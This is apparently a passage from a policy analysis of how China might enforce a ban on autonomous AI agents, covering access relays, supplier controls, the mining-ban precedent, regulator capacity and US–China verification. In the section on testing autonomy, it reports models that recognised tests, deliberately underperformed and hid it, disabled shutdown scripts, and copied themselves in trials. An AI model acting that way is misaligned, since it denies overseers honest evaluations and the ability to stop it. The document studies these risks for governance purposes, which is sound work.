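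In May 2026 a Shanghai relay operator who used the name "Guapi" announced that he was closing his relay. He wrote that police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models, that he was out on bail, and that he expected to be convicted. This is his own account, and the outcome of his case is unknown. Other operators closed their relays after reading his announcement.

The Ministry of State Security warned the public about relays on 8 June. In *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, Jiang (2026) reports that the ministry acknowledged that some operators were legitimate and others unreliable, and was concerned about leaks and illegal trade in users' data. It asked people to choose authorised services and did not threaten customers. In *清查AI中转站*, 田畅 (2026) sees the checks on relays that followed as extending Chinese control from models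 to the interfaces people use to reach them.

Lawyers quoted in these reports say an operator who gets round a foreign company's access controls may be guilty of breaking into a computer system. A law professor quoted by IT之家 says someone who resells access on a large scale without the right licence may be running an illegal business. Another relay operator told 中国新闻周刊 that relays themselves are legal, but that some use illegal methods.

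The trade continued after the summer. By September, more than 80,000 relay servers were connecting users in China to American models, according to Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026). In October, sellers on second-hand shopping sites were still renting out accounts for Chinese models. A state radio reporter paid 4.7 yuan for ten minutes on someone else's Kimi account.

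### Punishment for output and for use

A ban would punish people for running an agent even if nobody complained about the result. The published cases punish something else.

| Person | What officials, courts or rights holders objected to | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Alien Chat's developers | Obscene chats | Four years and 18 months in prison |
| Shanghai relay operator | How he obtained access to models | Detention, then bail |
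| Sellers of tutorials and tools | Promotion of unauthorised AI | Removal of posts and listings, penalties on accounts |
| User who trained a "Medusa" image model | Use of a copyrighted character | Civil suit |
| OpenClaw users at home | Security risks | Advice |

Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) describes the Medusa case, which came before a Shanghai court in 2025. A user of an image platform had trained a LoRA, a small add-on that changes what a model draws, on pictures of an animated character. The plaintiff sued both the user and the platform. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reported in July that courts can also hold ordinary users responsible for what they generate.

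Harmful output is easier to prosecute than private use because there is usually a witness or a victim. A user complained about Alien Chat, and the chats were stored on the server as evidence. Nobody has a reason to complain if the programmer in Chengdu lets her agent pay her electricity bill. Police would have to examine her computer, and its logs might not show whether she had approved the payment.

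The authorities would also need a law from the legislature before they could detain people for using agents privately or make such use a crime. Until then, police could only pursue users for other offences, such as breaking into an account or running an unlicensed business.

### Control through suppliers

Most agents that people run at home depend on companies for a model, a server or a way to pay. Officials could try to reach individuals through those companies, as they already do with chatbots.

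**Real-name account rules** would help most because they let a model company tell the police who is paying for an agent's requests. But the trade in rented accounts makes this identification less reliable. If someone runs an agent through the Kimi account in the radio report, the records identify the seller. Some API keys on sale are stolen, so their records identify a person who knows nothing about the agent.

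**Model companies and cloud providers** could cut off an agent without locating its owner. Tencent and others could withdraw their one-click OpenClaw installations within hours. Model companies can also look for patterns typical of agents, such as hundreds of requests an hour that mention tools and earlier steps, though they would sometimes mistake a programmer's legitimate software for an agent. An Alibaba Cloud expert quoted by Xinhua advised companies to run OpenClaw in the cloud for security, and doing so would also make those agents easier to switch off.

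**Model-hosting sites** are a weaker point of control. Officials could order Alibaba to remove models that work well as agents from ModelScope, its large Chinese hosting site. The main foreign site, Hugging Face, has been inaccessible from mainland China without special tools since 2023. But removing a model from a site doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. According to Gordon, Alibaba claims over one billion downloads for its Qwen models.

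**Payment services** could refuse to serve sellers of banned agents or access. 央视新闻 noted in its report on the security ministry's warning that the relays accept mainstream Chinese payment methods, so WeChat Pay and Alipay could close many of them by freezing merchants' accounts. Some sellers would switch to cryptocurrency and lose most of their ordinary customers. Freezing accounts wouldn't affect free software, since nobody pays for it.

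**Blocking foreign services** has the clearest record, but its effect is limited. China blocks ChatGPT, and American companies refuse Chinese customers, but people still reach the models through thousands of small relay servers. Using these relays is less secure. Researchers who tested more than 400 of them found nine that inserted malicious code into their answers. A cautious user might give up a foreign agent for that reason, but could replace it with a Chinese open-weight model.

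These measures would work best against the people who queued outside Tencent, most of whom needed an engineer to install the software. They would do little to stop a user who knows how to run a model offline.

### The 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining

China has already tried to end Bitcoin mining, a computing activity that people can carry out at home. Miners run machines that try to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the first miner to solve it receives new coins. In May 2021 a State Council committee called for a crackdown on mining. Provinces began to close mines, and in June Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 suspected sites. In September the state planning agency and ten other bodies published a notice that banned new mines and ordered the gradual closure of existing ones.

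The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, estimated each country's share of mining until early 2022. The figure for 2025 comes from Hashrate Index, a mining data service.

| Date | China's estimated share of global Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | about 75% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |
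| October 2025 | 14% |

Cambridge's figure of zero was almost certainly wrong. Cambridge located miners by the internet addresses they used to connect to mining pools, where miners share their work and rewards. Chinese miners could hide behind foreign addresses, and Cambridge suggested that some had done so until they felt safe enough to stop. The later figures are uncertain for the same reason. CryptoQuant, a data company, put China's share at 15 to 20 per cent in late 2025.

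The ban still had a large effect. Big mines closed within months, and many owners moved their machines to Kazakhstan or the United States. But the fall in China's share of worldwide mining overstates the decline in mining there, because the worldwide total grew about sixfold between spring 2021 and late 2025. On these estimates, miners in China did nearly twice as much computation in 2025 as just before the ban, though newer machines use less electricity for the same work.

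The government managed this without a special law. The September notice relied on planning controls, bank restrictions and higher electricity prices, which raised the rate for mines by at least 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Officials could similarly make agents expensive by telling model companies to charge much more for the long runs of requests that agents produce. OpenClaw's decline suggests many people would stop using agents if the price rose.

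Electricity use was also the main way to find miners, but it wouldn't reveal agents running at home. A common mining machine in 2021 drew about 3 kilowatts day and night, roughly ten times the average consumption of a Chinese household, and a power company could see that in its own records. A laptop that sends requests to a hosted model uses no more electricity than one that plays films, and in those records a gaming computer running a model locally looks the same as one running games. Electricity records are more useful against the data centres that train and run large models.

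Network traffic also exposed cryptocurrency miners. In late 2021, telecommunications officials in Jiangsu looked for connections to mining pools and found about 4,500 IP addresses, some at universities and state bodies. Agents are harder to identify this way because they have no equivalent of a mining pool. An agent that uses a hosted model sends encrypted requests to the same company as a chatbot does, and one that runs offline may send no requests.

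The hardware also differs. Most Bitcoin machines can only mine, so an inspector who finds a shed full of them needs little further proof. An agent runs on a computer that its owner also uses for work, and the owner can delete the agent in a minute.

A ban on agents would be easier to enforce than the ban on mining in one respect. A miner who had bought a machine could keep using it without permission from any company except the power supplier. Most OpenClaw users needed a model company to answer every request, and few companies in China have models that people want to use as agents. Officials could probably stop home agents much faster by giving orders to those companies than by inspecting homes.

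A programmer in Chengdu who already had the model on her disk would keep her agent after a ban. Officials would probably learn of it only if she told someone or if the agent did something that another person noticed.

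## Administrative capacity, political will and outside verification

An agent ban would require the CAC, which was already short of capacity in 2024, to run a harder test on each product. The ban would also need the support of leaders who are encouraging the whole economy to use agents. If the ban were part of an international agreement, other governments would want proof that China was enforcing it, and the public filing lists would provide very little.

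### The CAC's workload

Between April and June 2024, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with AI filings. By August 2024 it had accepted 190 generative AI services, or about 16 a month since the first approvals a year earlier. In September and October 2026 it accepted about 67 a month. The CAC may have found more testers, passed more work to provincial offices and contractors, or checked each product less closely, but the filing figures alone don't show which.

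The CAC has dealt with a similar overload by requiring fewer companies to apply. From September 2022, companies that sent large amounts of personal data abroad needed a CAC security assessment. In March 2024 the CAC raised the main threshold for ordinary personal data from 100,000 people to 1 million. Bit Wise reports that officials did this partly because they could not keep up with the applications. Under an agent ban, the same pressure could lead the CAC to exempt small developers, who are already the hardest to find.

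Staff numbers would probably not be the main obstacle. As a rough calculation, suppose 100 products a month each went through three rounds of a 200-task test, and a tester spent five minutes checking the record of each task. That would take 5,000 hours a month, or about 30 full-time staff. A national government could easily spare that many, though a small provincial office could not. It would be harder to find people who can design the tasks and interpret the records.

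Contractors could supply some of those people. But the CAC's contractors are unnamed, so outsiders can't judge their skills or check whether they also work for the companies they test. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Chinese standards also allow developers to commission safety assessments from third parties. An assessor that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. A ban would work better if officials chose the assessor and the developer only paid for the assessment.

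### Whether the testers can judge autonomy

The current testers' experience is mostly in judging content. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the government institute behind November's industry pact on agents, acknowledged more broadly in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that AI safety was becoming harder to test and that traditional management methods did not fit AI well.

One difficulty is that an agent may behave differently when officials are watching. In its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the standards committee TC260, which works under the CAC's guidance, cites industry reports of models that recognised a test, deliberately performed worse and hid what they had done. It also cites reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down.

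A developer could also cheat, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Cheating would be easier with an agent, because the company opens the accounts that officials use and could make the agent ask for approval only in those accounts. To catch this, inspectors would need to buy the product anonymously after launch and repeat the tests.

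Some Chinese researchers already test for loss of control. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open-weight models the tools to act on a computer and told them to copy themselves. Meta's model succeeded in half of the trials and Alibaba's in 90 per cent. The trials showed that the models could copy themselves, but not that they would try to without being told.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a broader set of tests in July 2025, covering seven risks, including self-replication, strategic deception and uncontrolled AI research. No model crossed the laboratory's "red lines", but some reasoning models crossed its lower warning lines for self-replication and deception.

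China has researchers who could help design tests for a ban. Their published work evaluates models in experiments, but the CAC would have to test finished products, each with its own tools, permissions and settings. It is not publicly known whether these researchers do any testing for the CAC. China also has an AI Safety and Development Association, founded in 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, but it is a network of existing institutions and has no power over filings.

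### Adoption targets and local subsidies

In its August 2025 "AI Plus" opinions, the State Council set targets for adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A ban on autonomous agents would make these targets harder to reach, though not impossible. An assistant that asks before every payment is still an agent under the official definition, so it could count towards the targets and be legal under the ban. But people might use such an assistant less if it kept interrupting them, and companies would save much less labour than they hoped.

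Local governments have their own reasons to resist a ban. Pi and colleagues see Shenzhen's subsidy of up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm as a way to encourage compliance and attract AI firms. The maximum subsidy is ten times the ordinary maximum fine that the CAC can set by itself. Hefei and Wuxi also subsidised OpenClaw projects despite the central government's warnings.

Subsidies like Shenzhen's help officials get systems declared, the first step in enforcing a ban, because a company has to file before it can collect the money. They would stop helping once agents were illegal. A city could even subsidize an autonomous product that its developer had filed as an ordinary assistant.

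The provincial cyberspace offices that handle filings are also part of provincial party organisations, whose leaders want local companies to grow. If Zhejiang tested agents strictly and a neighbouring province did not, a developer could set up a subsidiary in that province and file there. The CAC could prevent this by running the tests centrally, but it would then have to do the work it now shares with the provinces.

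### The argument that China regulates AI lightly by design

Angela Huyue Zhang, the legal scholar who described the AI filing as closer to registration than licensing, argues that this leniency is deliberate. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, she writes that China's AI rules give the public little protection. In her view, they signal to companies and investors that the state supports the industry, and help coordinate the businesses, universities and local governments developing it. She expects this approach to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage, but warns that rules may lag so far behind the technology that serious accidents follow.

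The revision of the 2023 Measures supports her argument, since officials dropped fines from the draft and exempted internal use. The 2026 Agent Opinions fit it too, because half of their items promote particular uses of agents. The pre-launch tests of chatbots are evidence against it, but they mostly concern content. China could be strict about political content but lenient about autonomy, which a ban on agents would have to restrict.

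Zhang's article predates China's rules on human-like AI services, which made ByteDance and Alibaba withdraw popular features. Those rules show that officials will restrict an AI product to protect children and prevent emotional dependence, but they are weaker evidence of whether officials would restrict software that raises productivity.

### Official concern about losing control

Chinese officials have publicly taken loss of control seriously since at least September 2024, when TC260 published the first edition of its safety framework. The Straits Times reports that the first edition described a possible future in which AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. The second edition, published in September 2025, added the idea of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What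 to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes that edition as showing growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

In the third edition, published on 14 September 2026, TC260 now lists attempts to deceive testers and refuse instructions among the existing weaknesses of models, and gives agents their own category of risk. The preface calls for vigilance about self-improving AI, in case its speed and direction exceed what people can predict or control.

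An appendix on agents comes close to the action-based definition of a ban. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, the appendix calls for each agent to have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and for a person to approve high-risk operations. When an organisation retires an agent, it should withdraw the agent's credentials and clear up any processes still running.

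The framework is not binding, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told a state television programme that regulators can still use it to assess companies, according to CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the CAC's own data and technology centre helped to draft the framework, so it is better evidence of concern inside the CAC than a diplomat's speech would be. If the mandatory agent standard now being drafted included the approval requirement, it could have much of the effect of an agent ban, even if China never called it a ban.

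But the same document lists innovation as the first priority and says developers will have room to make mistakes in regulatory sandboxes, where they can try new products under supervision. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, another version of the same Reuters report, says officials generally see AI as powerful but governable through standards, regulation and state oversight. Officials with that view would be more likely to set conditions for agents than to ban them.

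China's leaders have made similar statements. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". In September a Foreign Ministry spokesman called for safeguards to be put in place promptly to stop AI from getting out of control, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Neither statement commits China to restricting autonomy, since an official could argue that a stop button provides enough control.

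In an article published on 13 September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. A Chinese ban would do nothing about those models, and officials who share his concern might want more capable Chinese agents to defend against them.

### Sudden changes of policy in other industries

Beijing can turn against an industry after years of supporting it. On 24 July 2021 the central offices of the Communist Party and the State Council published an opinion against private tutoring. Companies that taught school subjects had to become non-profit and could no longer raise money on the stock market, and most weekend and holiday classes had to stop. By early 2022 the education ministry counted fewer than 10,000 tutoring centres for these subjects, down from about 124,000. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies,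 had dismissed 60,000 people.

Officials achieved most of this before a dedicated penalty rule took effect in October 2023. A joint order from the party and the government was enough to make local authorities act, even though it was not a law. Beijing could issue a similar order against agents. This would give the CAC strong political backing while the State Council worked on heavier fines, although individual penalties would still be open to legal challenge.

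China has also reversed a policy that Xi had personally supported. He defended the zero-Covid controls at the party congress in October 2022, but the government abandoned most of them on 7 December, after protests and a rapid spread of infections.

In *High Wire*, her book on technology companies, Zhang describes regulators who leave a favoured industry alone until the leadership changes its mind, and then compete to show how strict they are. If she is right, current leniency is a poor guide to what officials would do after a serious accident.

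The tutoring case is still an imperfect comparison. Officials blamed tutoring for the high cost of raising children and for low birth rates, and the country gave up little strategic advantage by shrinking the industry. They see AI as a source of growth and a field in which China must keep up with the United States. An accident would therefore have to be severe, and clearly caused by an agent's autonomy, before officials preferred a general ban to a narrower response. If an agent emptied thousands of bank accounts, the obvious first step would be to bar agents from making payments.

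### The dialogue with the United States

An agreement with Washington could change that calculation by reducing the fear of falling behind. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during recent trade talks (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*). After Xi met President Donald Trump in Washington that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

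Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans in a speech that month. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he mentioned a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents and an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes him directly. The article presents the dialogue as newly established and doesn't mention a formal session under the new name.

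In the latest reported step, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is more general, with Xi calling for joint work to keep AI under human control. The pledge extends a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

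The talks are still far from an agent ban. Trump said that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards, but when asked what these would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he also rejected any "globalist" regulation that would restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* (2026). China would have little reason to ban its own agents as part of a bargain if the United States would not restrict American ones.

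Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at Tsinghua University, said in September that it was still unclear how serious an incident must be before one country notifies another through the warning channel, according to 联合早报's *AI失控风险浮现 专家吁建立多层防线加强跨国合作* (2026). The channel also would not show whether a ban was working, because each government would decide what to report about its own companies.

### What a foreign government can learn from the register

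Anyone abroad can download the CAC's lists, as Pi and colleagues did, but the lists leave out the self-assessments, test results and any refusals, so they would be weak evidence of compliance with a ban. If China announced a ban and no product called an agent appeared on the lists for the next six months, companies might have stopped making autonomous agents, but they might equally have filed them as assistants, kept them for internal use, or still be waiting for approval. Existing entries might not show compliance either, because a product could keep its name and number after its developer removed its ability to act without human approval.

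Foreign governments can learn more by testing the products themselves, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Kimi K3. An embassy could buy a phone in Beijing and check whether the phone's assistant asks for permission before paying a bill. If officials ran such checks on the most popular products every month, they would notice any widespread cheating in the consumer market, but they would learn nothing about agents that companies do not sell.

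### The access needed to confirm a ban

To confirm more than that, foreign inspectors would need access that the filing system does not give them.

| What inspectors would want to confirm | Access they would need |
|---|---|
| The CAC turns autonomous products away | Records of refused, stalled and withdrawn filings |
| Accepted products ask before acting | Self-assessments, test records and the right to repeat tests anonymously |
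| Developers do not run banned agents internally | Visits to laboratories, records of computer use and private interviews with staff |
| Nobody is hiding a large project | Inspections at short notice, including at sites that China has not declared |

China could provide the first two fairly easily, because the CAC or its contractors should already hold most of the documents. It could limit the risk to trade secrets by letting inspectors read files in a secure room in Beijing without taking copies.

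The other two would be much more intrusive. Anthropic has proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, where they could see internal agents as well as public ones. The Standard notes that China has not proposed anything similar. China would probably demand equal access to American laboratories, and both countries would worry that inspectors were collecting technical secrets for their own companies.

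Nuclear inspections show why access to undeclared sites matters. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Governments later agreed on a protocol that gave inspectors wider access. Inspectors looking for AI models would face a harder search, because a company can copy a model to another building in minutes and leave no radioactive traces. They would have a better chance of finding the large data centres that train the most capable models, because these centres need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.

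### State and military users

The filing rules cover some government services. Beijing's citizen hotline, for example, registered its "intelligent agent" because the public uses it. But an agent that helps officials inside a ministry is outside the 2023 Measures, like one used inside a company, because it doesn't serve the public. If the State Council wanted a ban to bind ministries and police forces, it would have to name them in the regulation and appoint someone with the authority to inspect them, since a provincial cyberspace office would be badly placed to investigate the police.

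The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, and the Cybersecurity Law leaves it to the commission to set the rules for protecting military networks. The CAC therefore could not extend a ban to the military by amending its measures. The commission would have to issue a matching order, and outsiders would probably never see it or learn how well units followed it.

The Shenzhen pledge, as Bessent described it, would not fill this gap because it concerns "major" military actions and includes no inspections. An agent that broke into foreign networks for an intelligence service would fall outside the filing rules, and each government could decide for itself that the break-in was not a major military action.
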